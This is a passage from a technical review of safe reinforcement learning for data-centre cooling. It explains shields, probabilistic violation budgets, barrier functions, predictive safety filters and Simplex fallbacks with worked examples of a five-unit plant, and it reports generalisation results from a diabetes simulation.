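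Small modelling choices can change the ceiling, which is the highest temperature at which the policy may leave the spare idle. The ceiling falls from 29 to 27.5 °C if a unit can fail just after the policy has sent its command and no local controller starts the spare, because the policy then responds a minute later. With temperature bands of 1 °C, the model has to round each 1.5 °C of warming up to two whole bands, which lowers the ceiling to 28 °C. Bands of 0.5 °C bring it back to 29 °C, but the model then needs three times as many bands as it would at a width of 1.5 °C.

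### Offering safe commands or replacing unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield comes before the policy and gives it a list of safe commands to choose from. Luo and colleagues' controller similarly discarded candidates with a predicted violation, but it used learned predictions instead of a solved game. A post-posed shield comes after the policy. It passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces unsafe ones.

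A post-posed shield suits a policy that is already trained, because the policy needs no changes and no information about the shield. If the policy ranks several commands by preference, the shield can interfere less by sending the first safe one.

Replacing a command complicates learning because the original command never reached the plant and so has no reward of its own. The program can record either a penalty for that command or the reward from its replacement. With the second method, the policy may learn to keep proposing unsafe commands, since they lead to good results as long as the shield corrects them.

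### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded plant never breaks the rule, however badly the policy is trained, and that the shield always leaves at least one command available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It refuses a command only if some plant consistent with the model and with everything observed so far could break the rule after that command, no matter what the policy did next.

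These results assume that the run starts in the safe set, that the sensors report the state correctly and that the model covers everything the plant does. If the real plant does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won by the controller, so the proof no longer guarantees safety after that. In the example plant, a second failure, a spare that takes three minutes to start or a heat load above 1,000 kW would each fall outside the model.

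A learning algorithm can still converge when a shield is in place. The plant and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm proved to find the best policy in such a process will find the best one the shield allows. For this to hold, the policy generally has to observe the shield's internal state, and a post-posed shield has to choose its replacement actions by a fixed rule.

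In the experiments, computing a shield took two seconds or less for the tank, two small grid worlds and a simulated car. Shielded and unshielded policies both learned the best way to run the tank, but the shielded ones learned it much sooner. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In an Atari submarine game, the shield enforced its rules without changing the score. Penalties for refused commands didn't always help. In the larger grid world, only a policy that ranked three commands and received no penalties found the shortest route.

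### Shields that accept some risk

The example plant's shield allows for only one failure. If the disturbance could stop a second unit, the iteration would remove every state and leave no safe set, because three units can't carry the load and the room would eventually pass 32 °C from any starting temperature. This would happen even though two failures close together are very unlikely. Probabilistic shields avoid this by accounting for the probability of each disturbance.

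Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute v(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the controller can still achieve after sending command a. Their shield allows the command if

δ · v(a) ≤ v_min

where v_min is the value for the safest command in that state and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, a command may carry up to twice the lowest possible risk. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest commands. Because the limit is relative, at least one command always passes, even in a state where every option is dangerous. In the single-failure model of the example plant, however, a plant with five units running has a lowest risk of zero. Twice zero is still zero, so the shield refuses the same commands to idle the spare as before.

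They tested the shield on versions of the game Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead. Averages over 300 training games were:

| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won, without and with the shield | Average score, without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | 4%, 84% | −360, 535 |
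| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | 4%, 40% | −196, 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 61 minutes | 1%, 7% | −221, −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | 0%, 0% | −129, 340 |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse where forklifts had to avoid each other, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. These figures come from training, when an unshielded policy makes most of its mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how finished policies compare.

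Limiting the risk of each command doesn't limit the total risk. If a shield allowed a new 0.1% risk of overheating every minute, the chance of overheating within a day would be 76%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that for any δ and any overall limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system in which Jansen and colleagues' shield fails to enforce that limit.

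### Spending a violation budget

To limit the total risk, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a violation budget q to each state. It is the highest probability of a violation that the policy may still incur from there on. At the start, q equals the overall limit p. With every command, the policy also chooses a budget q(s′) for each state s′ that could come next, subject to two conditions:

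Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q(s)

q(s′) ≥ β(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, so on average the budget can't grow. β(s′) is an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the controller does everything it can to avoid one. The second condition therefore prevents the policy from entering a state with a budget below this bound.

Suppose the operator of the example plant accepts a 0.5% chance of overheating in a day. At the earlier rate of one failure a year per running unit, each hour of idling the spare above 29 °C adds about 0.046 percentage points to the chance of overheating. The policy can run the plant this way for about eleven hours before the shield makes it cool the room or start the fifth unit to stay within the limit. The policy can also choose which hours to idle the spare, such as those when doing so saves the most energy.

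If the operator renews this budget every day and the policy always uses all of it, the chance of at least one overheating in a year is 84%. A budget therefore has to cover the whole period the operator cares about.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses commands and budgets within these conditions keeps its violation probability at or below p, even before training. They also prove that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the limit. If β is approximate, the reward approaches the best possible value as β improves, as long as some policy can stay strictly below p. The proofs require finitely many states and commands, and known probabilities for everything that affects safety. Stopping an ordinary iterative calculation of β early gives a value that is too low, which would break the guarantee, so they use a method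 that approaches the true value from both above and below.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six small tasks, with limits on the violation probability from 0.1% to 5%. The largest, another version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states. The shielded policy stayed within its limit throughout training in all six. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded policy in most tasks, and much more slowly in two where it had to find a way around lava on the direct route. Constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method also seemed to learn the constraints but earned clearly less reward. The researchers suggest that these methods learn slowly when limits are very tight.

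A shield that doesn't get budgets from the policy has to either block some safe policies or let some unsafe ones through. Suppose half of all days are hot, idling the spare in a warm room for a day carries a 1% risk, and the overall limit is 0.5%. A policy that takes this risk only on hot days meets the limit exactly, but a policy that takes it every day exceeds it. On a hot day, both policies send the same command, and the shield can't distinguish them because it has no information about what either would have done on a mild day.

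Heck and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system in which no shield can make every policy safe without changing any safe policy. They offer a pessimistic shield, which assumes the policy took the greatest possible risks everywhere else, and an optimistic shield, which assumes it took the smallest. The pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their tests it allowed the same commands as a shield that permits no risk. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit.

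Requiring the policy to divide its budget among the possible days in advance avoids the dilemma, because the policy then also commits to a share for the days that don't happen. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shield with such budgets is safe and allows every safe policy, even where engineers know the probabilities only within a range.

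None of this is a problem when the limit is zero, because the original kind of shield then blocks every unsafe policy and no safe one, as Heck and colleagues point out. Engineers can therefore keep the single-failure game for the example plant's hard limit, use a probability budget only for rarer events such as a second failure, and tell the operator what that budget is.

### When the model gets too large

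Each detail added to the model multiplies the number of states. The example plant has 24 states only because the model counts units instead of identifying them and allows few combinations. If each of the five units can be running, idle, starting or failed, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or 4,096 states with four temperature bands. Giving each unit its own two-hour timer, counted in minutes, to prevent frequent switching multiplies this by 120⁵, for a total of about 100 trillion states.

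Engineers can reduce the number of states by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. Because the five units are identical, engineers only need to count how many are in each condition, which reduces 1,024 combinations to 56. Jansen and colleagues left out which dots the player had already collected, since the dots affect only the score, and this cut one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They then looked only ten steps ahead, which let them treat each decision as a separate problem with about a million states.

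In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the shield during operation instead. While the system carries out one command, a program works out which states could come next and how risky each command would be in them. It examines only states that the system comes near. The method can't guarantee that the calculation finishes in time, so the system needs a safe way to wait. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes has more time for the calculation than most controllers.

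A shield that checks only a few steps ahead can miss a danger. In the example plant, round 1 of the iteration finds only the violations possible within one step, so it still allows an idle spare at 30 °C. The shield has to check at least as far ahead as the spare takes to start, and further if other equipment responds more slowly.

### When the shield refuses too much

A shield that assumes the worst at every step may refuse commands that would almost never do harm, and coarse temperature bands make such refusals more common. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ whenever the policy stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. In a cooling plant, this would relax the protection whenever the energy savings levelled off, so it is a poor choice for a hard limit, though it may be reasonable in a game.

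Heck and colleagues' alternative keeps its guarantee. Their shield at first allows only the safest commands. After each run, it adds commands that the policy proposed, one at a time, if the total risk would stay within the limit even under the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow. It must wait until the run ends because, as they show, adding commands during a run can allow an unsafe policy. The shield becomes more permissive with experience, but this may require a very large record of past runs.

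A strict shield can also help a policy learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world with an adversary that tries to catch the player. The paper reports that a policy behind a zero-risk shield quickly learned to reach its goal because it didn't have to discover by trial and error how to avoid the adversary.

### When the policy depends on its shield

A policy trained behind a shield may never learn what the shield protects against. If the shield blocks every command to stop a unit above 29 °C, training never includes the overheating that could follow, and the policy may learn to rate that command as highly as any other.

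Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielding improved performance during learning in every case. But when they removed the shield, most of the policies trained behind it behaved less safely than policies trained without one, even when the shield had penalized the policy for every blocked command. A similar problem occurred in Eichelbeck and colleagues' simulated house.

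The simplest answer is to keep the shield on permanently, as Alshiekh and colleagues and Könighofer and colleagues both recommend. A precomputed shield takes little computation to run because it only looks up the plant's current state in a table. If the shield fails, a fallback controller should take over the plant, because a policy trained with a shield may be less safe after losing it than a policy trained without one.

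*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes gradually removing the shield during training. At each step the shield acts only with a probability that falls over time, so the policy experiences the results of unsafe commands and learns to avoid them. This means carrying out some of those commands, and the method is meant for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical. For a cooling plant, engineers could do this training in a simulator and then switch the shield back on before the policy controls real equipment.

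## Correcting continuous commands at run time

At each step, a shield for continuous commands checks the policy's command against a model of the plant. If the command fails the check, the shield calculates a safe one and sends that instead. It can't look commands up in a finite table because fan speeds, valve positions and temperature setpoints can take any value in a range.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) require such a check to pass a command only if every state it could lead to is within the limits and has a passing command of its own. A plant that starts in a state with a passing command will therefore have one at every later step. Alshiekh and colleagues' safe set has the same property, but a continuous plant has too many states to remove the unsafe ones one by one, so engineers need equations to define the set. These equations are often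 approximate, so the check may refuse some safe commands, but it must never pass an unsafe one.

### Sending the nearest safe command

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, give data-centre cooling as a use for their correction, which sends the safe command nearest to the policy's. It predicts each quantity that has a limit, such as air temperature, with a model that is linear in the command:

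c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the present value, a is the list of commands, and g(s) is how much each command changes the value over one step. A small neural network supplies g(s). If the policy proposes a_π and the limit is C, the program solves

minimise ½ ‖a − a_π‖², subject to c(s) + g(s) · a ≤ C

When at most one limit binds, the answer takes two lines of arithmetic:

λ = max( 0, ( c(s) + g · a_π − C ) / ( g · g ) )

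a* = a_π − λg

Suppose the air in the example plant is at 31.8 °C, and the policy controls a fan and a valve. The model has no constant term, so a command of zero must leave the temperature unchanged. Both commands are therefore in percentage points above or below the settings that hold the temperature steady. In this illustration, each extra point of fan speed cools the room by 0.03 °C over the next step, and each extra point of valve opening cools it by 0.04 °C.

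The policy's command would turn the fan down by 10 points and the valve down by 5, warming the room to 32.3 °C. This is 0.3 °C over the limit, so λ = 0.3 / 0.0025 = 120. The corrected command turns the fan down by 6.4 points and the valve down by 0.2, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 32 °C.

"Nearest" here refers to the numbers in the command, not to energy use. The correction would be the same even if opening the valve used ten times as much electricity as speeding up the fan. But it would change if engineers measured fan speed in revolutions per minute instead of per cent, so they have to choose the scales carefully.

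The two-line formula can also fail if two limits bind at once, for example on temperature and humidity, because it corrects for only one of them. It can return a fan speed above 100%, since it doesn't include the equipment's limits. A general solver for quadratic programs can handle both problems, but it takes longer.

Looking only one step ahead is a more serious weakness. Dalal and colleagues argue that physical systems respond quickly enough that looking one or a few steps ahead is sufficient if the limit leaves some slack. They suggest setting the program's temperature limit below the operator's. With the spare idle, the example plant would need at least 3 °C of slack to survive a failure.

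They tested the method on four simulated tasks, in which a policy had to move a ball to a target or steer a spaceship without touching the walls. The linear model learned from 1,000 episodes of random commands before policy training began. Over ten training runs per task, the corrected policies never broke a limit. Policies penalized for getting near the walls kept breaking limits at all six penalty distances the researchers tried.

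When the researchers held one random command fixed throughout each episode, the model's prediction error fell but its corrections got worse. The quality of the corrections depended on how widely the commands varied in the data, but few operators would let a program send random commands to a working plant.

### Limiting how fast the room warms

A control barrier function limits how fast a plant may approach its limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the method, mainly for robots and cars. It starts with a function h(x) of the plant's state x, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For h to be a control barrier function, some available command must satisfy this condition in every state:

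dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The plant may therefore move quickly towards the edge when it is far away, but must slow down as it gets closer. At the edge, h may not fall any further.

For the example plant, let h = 32 °C − T and α(h) = h / 600 s. The condition becomes

(heat − cooling) / heat capacity ≤ (32 °C − T) / 600 s

With 1,000 kW of heat and a heat capacity of 10,000 kJ/K, the least cooling allowed at 31 °C is

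1,000 − 10,000 × 1/600 ≈ 983 kW

The minimum cooling power is 950 kW at 29 °C and the full 1,000 kW at 32 °C. By contrast, a projection that looks one minute ahead would accept 833 kW at 31 °C, because the room would not reach 32 °C until the end of that minute.

At each step, the program sends the command that meets the barrier condition and is closest to the policy's. Finding this command is another small quadratic program, as long as the command enters the plant's equation linearly. If the policy always asks for too little cooling, the room warms from 29 °C to about 30.9 °C in ten minutes and then approaches 32 °C ever more slowly without reaching it.

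The condition also applies beyond the limit. At 33 °C it requires 1,017 kW of cooling, which slowly brings the room back to 32 °C. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a plant out of its safe region. The calculation depends on knowing the heat load, so if the estimate is 50 kW too low, the required cooling will be too low by the same amount.

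Engineers choose the 600 seconds. A shorter time lets the policy run closer to the limit before the program corrects its commands, but it must be at least as long as the interval between commands because the proof assumes continuous correction. If the plant holds 950 kW from 29 °C, the room reaches 30.5 °C after five minutes. After 15 minutes, the interval in Wang and colleagues' simulations, it reaches 33.5 °C, even though the command satisfied the condition when the program sent it.

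Many plants have a further delay because a valve changes the water temperature first and the air temperature later. The air's present rate of warming then doesn't depend on the present command, so the program has nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues handle this by constraining the second derivative instead:

d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁h − k₂ · dh/dt

The constants k₁ and k₂ have to suit the plant's starting state, and longer chains of delays need higher derivatives.

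A barrier condition enforced at run time guarantees safety, provided that the model is right and the plant can supply the cooling. Su and colleagues list barrier functions among the methods that only encourage a policy to be safe, but they are classifying methods that change the learning process.

### When no command is enough

The four running units of the example plant can supply 17 kW more than the 983 kW required at 31 °C. If one fails, the other three can supply only 750 kW, and no fan or valve setting will satisfy the condition. The program can run them at full output and start the spare unit, but the room reaches 34 °C before the spare delivers any cooling.

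By definition, h is a control barrier function only if the equipment can satisfy the condition in every state. The plain distance to 32 °C doesn't qualify here because, with three units running, 750 kW is enough to satisfy the condition only at 17 °C or below. According to the heat balance, however, the room can survive a failure from 29 °C.

Ames and colleagues describe a way to build a better h from a backup manoeuvre, such as braking hard in a car. Let ρ(x) be the distance to the physical limit and x_β(τ) the state the plant would reach after following the backup for a time τ. Then

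h(x) = the smallest value of ρ( x_β(τ) ) over all τ ≥ 0

A state is safe if the backup would keep the plant within its limit from then on. Under mild mathematical conditions, the backup satisfies the barrier condition in every safe state, so the program always has at least one safe command available.

In the example plant, the backup is to run every working unit at full output and start the spare. If one unit has failed and the spare needs r more seconds, then

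h = 32 − T − 250r / 10,000

As the room warms by 0.025 °C each second, the last term shrinks by the same amount, so h stays constant until the spare is ready. Engineers can prepare for a failure by assuming that one of the four running units fails now. Then r = 120 and h = 29 − T. The filter requires 983 kW at 28 °C and the full 1,000 kW at 29 °C, which four units can supply.

The barrier can't be used to decide when to stop a unit, because stopping one changes h abruptly. At 30 °C with five units running, h is 2 °C, and stopping the fifth unit immediately lowers it to −1 °C. A separate check has to reject that command, and the finite shield is well suited to this.

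A suitable h is often hard to find. Ames and colleagues note that a program can simulate the backup instead of using a formula, but it must also compute the slope of h, which becomes difficult for plants with many variables.

### Keeping a backup plan ready

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid the need for a formula by planning a backup at every step. Their predictive safety filter passes the policy's command on if it can find a safe plan that begins with that command. Otherwise it changes the command. Krasowski and colleagues write the calculation as

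minimise the distance between a_π and a₀

subject to s₍ₗ₊₁₎ = f(sₗ, aₗ) at each step l

every sₗ within the plant's limits and every aₗ within the equipment's range

s_L in M

The function f predicts the next state, and L is the number of steps in the plan. M is the safe terminal set, a region in which a known simple controller can keep the plant indefinitely. The program sends only the first command, a₀, then makes a new plan at the next step. If it can't find one, it follows the rest of the previous plan until the plant reaches M or it finds a new plan.

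Suppose three units of the example plant are carrying 750 kW at 31 °C, and the operator knows that the load will rise to 1,000 kW in three minutes. We ignore failures here. The policy sends a command every minute. Its first command would leave the fourth unit idle. The filter accepts this because the unit could still start one minute later and be ready when the load rises.

A minute later, the policy again proposes leaving the unit idle. If the unit started a minute after that, the plant would be 250 kW short for one minute and the room would reach 32.5 °C. The filter can't find a safe plan that leaves the unit idle, so it starts the unit, as its stored plan specified. A barrier condition based only on present temperatures would allow the unit to stay idle until the load rose, which would be too late to start it. To cover failures too, engineers can put the post-failure temperature limit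 into every step of the plan.

The plan is reliable only if its model and forecasts are accurate. Krasowski and colleagues point out that Wabersich and Zeilinger learn the plant's behaviour with a statistical model, so hard safety cannot be proven. Such a proof would require known bounds on the disturbances, and the filter would have to plan for the worst disturbances within those bounds.

Small errors can also make the original problem unsolvable. If the air is at 32.1 °C, no plan can keep every state at or below 32 °C, because the first state already breaks the limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second problem that allows violations but penalizes them, and that always has a solution. They prove that its commands bring the plant back towards states where the original filter works, and demonstrate this in numerical examples. The room may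 still spend some time above its limit, and four fully loaded units can't cool it until the fifth one starts.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, switches controllers instead of correcting individual commands. A policy runs the plant until a switching rule gives control to a fallback controller. Engineers don't have to analyse the policy, but they must know the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe.

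The rule therefore has to switch before the room reaches the limit. Suppose it checks the example plant once a minute, four units are running, and nothing else starts the spare after a failure. If a unit failed just after a check, the room would warm by 1.5 °C before the next check and by another 3 °C while the spare started. The rule therefore has to switch at 27.5 °C, which is also the finite shield's ceiling under the same delay.

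A fallback controller's good record can be misleading. If the fallback is the building's old program, and that program always kept all five units running, it never had to recover from a warm room with the spare unit idle. Engineers need to test it from the states in which a learned policy would leave the plant.

Returning control to the learned policy also requires a rule. Dalal and colleagues describe industrial systems in which the fallback controller stays in control until the plant is well away from its limits. Without that margin, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes and wear out the equipment. The fallback controller usually uses more energy, so frequent takeovers reduce the savings. Dalal and colleagues see their correction partly as a way to make takeovers rarer.

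### Tests in simulated data centres

Wang and colleagues compared several corrections in their simulated data hall, using policies that had all begun by imitation. The counts below are approximate, because the researchers report most of them as ratios:

| Correction | Violations in 50 days | Three-quarters of violations were smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Nearest safe command, linear model | 500 | 2.3 °C |
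| Nearest safe command, steady-state heat balance | 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Nearest safe command, heat balance over time | 5 | 0.8 °C |

The version of Simplex in this test switched only after the air had exceeded 32 °C. It then supplied air at the system's lowest temperature and highest flow rate. Every takeover therefore followed a violation, and an earlier switch would probably have done better.

The linear model, which followed the design of Dalal and colleagues, led to about as many violations as a penalty with no correction, but the violations were much smaller. The temperature of a data hall doesn't respond linearly to airflow, and when the researchers fitted the models to records from the conventional controller, the linear one predicted temperatures less accurately than either heat-balance model.

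The steady-state version assumes that the room settles within each 15-minute step. This assumption was less accurate in a hall with a different kind of cooling system, where the version led to more violations than any other method, including the penalty. The last version predicts how the temperature changes during the step and searches a grid of possible commands, which took at most 0.2 seconds. But it checks the average predicted temperature over the step, so a command could pass even if the air exceeded 32 °C near the end of the step.

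In the main test, the two heat-balance versions saved similar amounts of power, and both saved more than Simplex or the linear projection, so better protection didn't increase energy use.

Another test dealt with uneven temperatures in a detailed airflow simulation of a hall with 299 servers. Under the test's limit, the air leaving the servers could be no more than 20 °C warmer than the supply air. The full simulation was too slow to run at every step, so the researchers derived two fast approximations from 96 simulated cases. With the linear approximation, three-quarters of the violations during a month of training were below 1 °C. The nonlinear one kept the difference within the limit almost all the time. Both saved about 14% of total power compared with a conventional controller, while a policy trained only to save energy saved about 15% but often broke the limit.

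Because none of these policies could stop a cooling unit, the tests don't show how well any of the corrections protects a spare.

### Projecting, replacing or masking

Krasowski and colleagues group the methods by what they do to the policy's commands. Projection sends the nearest safe command. Replacement swaps an unsafe command for another safe one, which may be random or come from a fallback controller. Masking limits the policy to safe commands in the first place, as Alshiekh and colleagues' preemptive shield does. For a continuous command, the researchers propose squeezing the whole range into the safe part of it:

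a′ = a_safe,min + (a − a_min) × (width of safe range) / (width of full range)

Suppose all five units of the example plant are running at 31 °C. The policy can ask for anything from 0 to 1,250 kW of cooling, and the barrier condition requires at least 983 kW. The methods then send:

| Method (illustrative) | Policy asks for 500 kW | Policy asks for 1,100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 983 kW | 1,100 kW |
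| Random replacement | between 983 and 1,250 kW | 1,100 kW |
| Replacement by a fallback at full output | 1,250 kW | 1,100 kW |
| Masking by rescaling | 1,090 kW | 1,218 kW |

Rescaling changes the 1,100 kW request even though it was already safe. A policy can learn to allow for this, but one trained without the mask would overcool the room. The original version also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, which isn't the case here.

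The experiments compared the methods on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. They used five learning algorithms, with ten runs each, and all methods used the same safe set. No protected policy broke a limit, but unprotected ones still did after training had converged. On the drone task, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection.

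This may not apply to energy use. A random safe command helps a policy explore, but in a cooling plant it would often waste electricity. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing unsafe commands with a fallback command was also among the best methods when combined with a penalty. They cite a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues in which fallback commands worked better than random ones.

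Projection, by contrast, often leaves the plant exactly at the edge of its safe region, where a small error in the model can cause a violation. Krasowski and colleagues cite Fisac and colleagues, who argue that a command that moves the plant as far as possible from danger performs better in uncertain conditions. For a plant with a hard limit, engineers can keep the energy advantage of projection by tightening the limit to allow for the largest error they expect.

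### Training with the correction on

Suppose the policy requests 500 kW and the program sends 983 kW. As with a finite shield, the training record can pair the resulting reward with either the request or the corrected command. It can also contain the request with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or both the penalized request and the corrected command.

In the drone task, the penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions with both projection and replacement, and the protected policies did better than the average unprotected one. Without a penalty, projection did much worse than replacement. One likely reason is that every request below 983 kW produces the same cooling and reward, so the reward does not steer the policy towards safe requests. Recording the corrected command seemed to help with projection but reduced the reward with replacement.

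Some learning algorithms assume that every recorded command came from the current policy, and corrected commands break this assumption. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Gros and colleagues argue that algorithms that adjust the policy directly need to include the projection in their gradient calculations. Dalal and colleagues' correction allows this because its formula is differentiable almost everywhere.

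In Dalal and colleagues' tasks, policies learned much faster with the correction on, and in the spaceship tasks only the corrected policies learned at all. Part of the advantage arose because the tests ended an episode whenever a policy hit a wall, so uncorrected policies seldom reached their target. A fallback controller that keeps interrupting the policy has a similar effect in a plant. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequent takeovers under Simplex may slow learning for this reason.

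Training with the correction therefore seems to help more often than it harms, particularly with a penalty for corrected commands. Yang and colleagues' job-scheduling results also support this. As with a finite shield, the main danger is switching the correction off later. Engineers can monitor how often the program corrects a policy. If the rate doesn't fall during training, the policy is probably relying on the program to find safe commands.

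### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mainly on how well engineers can predict the plant's behaviour and on how far ahead they need to look:

| Correction | Knowledge of the plant | Commands | Computing at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line projection | roughly linear effect over one step | continuous, with one limit binding at a time | a few sums |
| Heat balance with grid search | heat balance fitted to ordinary records | one or two continuous commands | 0.2 s or less in Wang and colleagues' test |
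| Control barrier function | equation for the rate of change and an h the equipment can always satisfy | continuous, entering the equation linearly | a small quadratic program |
| Predictive safety filter | model and forecasts over several steps, and a safe terminal set | continuous; on/off commands make it much slower | an optimisation over the whole plan |
| Simplex | the states from which the fallback can recover | any | one check |

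A five-minute control step leaves enough time for most of these methods, but not for grid search when there are many commands. With 100 possible values per command, two commands give 10,000 combinations to check, and the 12 commands of Luo and colleagues' controller would give 10²⁴.

A combination of methods makes the most sense for the example plant. A finite shield can control when a unit may stop, and a barrier condition with h = 29 − T can correct the cooling output while the spare is idle. If the load will rise faster than a unit can start, the plant also needs a predictive filter. A local controller should start the spare after any failure, and a fallback controller should take over whenever the program can't find a safe command or doesn't finish in time.

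## Testing whether the limits hold when conditions change

Every protection described so far can fail when conditions change. Constrained training keeps a policy within its budget only under the training conditions, and a shield works only while its model and sensors represent the plant accurately. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold for a simplified model, guarantees that hold for disturbances within stated bounds, and evidence from hardware trials. It argues that these shouldn't all be called "safe" without qualification.

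Which guarantee fails depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example in a cooling plant | Guarantee lost | What can still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant dynamics | fouled chillers, or a spare that starts late | safe sets, barrier conditions and backup plans calculated for the old plant | bounds on commands |
| Disturbances | a load above the forecast, or a second failure | any guarantee that covers only smaller or fewer disturbances | guarantees whose bounds include the new disturbance |
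| Sensors | a thermometer that reads 1 °C low | every check that uses the reading | checks that use a separate sensor |
| States the policy visits | a warm room with the spare idle, which training never included | estimates of reward and constraint cost, and predictions from a learned model | a shield whose physical model is valid there |

One event can cause several of these changes. A heatwave adds heat, reduces how much the chillers can remove and puts the system in states that the policy's training data don't cover. A shield built for the worst case can tolerate changes within its bounds, but *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't cover abrupt changes beyond them.

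### A shield with the wrong heat load

A small error in the heat load is enough to defeat the example plant's barrier condition, which slows the room's warming as the air approaches 32 °C. Suppose the shield uses a heat load of 1,000 kW, but the servers produce 1,050 kW, which is 5% more. The policy saves energy by cooling as little as the shield allows:

cooling = 1,000 − 10,000 × (32 − T) / 600

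The room then warms, in °C per second, at a rate of

(1,050 − cooling) / 10,000 = 0.005 + (32 − T) / 600

This rate is zero only at T = 35. With five units running, the plant can supply the 1,050 kW of cooling needed to hold that temperature, so the room settles at 35 °C. If the room starts at 29 °C, it passes the limit after about seven minutes. The shield calculates that the room should stop warming at 32 °C, but at that temperature it is still warming by 0.3 °C a minute.

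With four units running, the plant can't supply more than 1,000 kW, and the temperature keeps rising at 18 °C an hour. The stricter barrier for an idle spare, h = 29 − T, brings the units to full output earlier, but the room still passes 32 °C ten minutes after it reaches 29 °C. Starting the fifth unit stops the rise, but the plant then needs all five units and has no spare.

When the plant has enough capacity, the overshoot is the error in the heat load, divided by the heat capacity and multiplied by the 600 seconds that the engineers chose:

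50 / 10,000 × 600 = 3 °C

Choosing 300 seconds would halve it, and adding 50 kW to the load in the shield's calculation would remove it. Neither change helps if only four units are running, because they can't provide the cooling the shield would request.

### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

The most direct test of constrained policies under changed dynamics is a medical study. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) used simulated people with diabetes. Every five minutes, a policy could recommend an insulin dose, which lowers blood glucose, or a meal, which raises it. The policy could not observe how strongly insulin acted on each patient or how quickly they absorbed food, and both varied between patients. A new patient is therefore like a plant whose equipment has changed in a way that its sensors don't detect.

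The simulator covered type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. In each of these nine groups, the researchers used each of eight constrained methods to train a policy on one patient. They tested each policy on nine other patients for seven simulated days, with no further training. They repeated the training three times.

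Their main score was time in range, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also calculated a risk index, which weighs dangerous readings more heavily, especially low ones. Their example safety requirements are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training and unseen |
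|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3, 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5, 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1, 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1, 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1, 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7, 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8, 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3, 20.0 |

Seven methods met both requirements on the training patient, but none did on the unseen patients. They lost 8 to 13 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day. PCPO performed poorly throughout, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to failed training.

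Changing the method mattered less than changing the patient. Among the seven methods that worked, the best and worst were 6.6 points apart on the training patient and 3.6 points apart on the others. Even the method with the best training result produced a policy that failed both requirements.

Training on a single patient is a severe test because it exposes the policy to no variation between patients. Kwon and colleagues chose it to represent a shortage of patient data and did not test whether training on several patients would have narrowed the gap. The table gives medical scores instead of the constraint cost used in training, so it shows that safety got worse but not how far the policies exceeded their budgets.

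### What a run-time shield recovered

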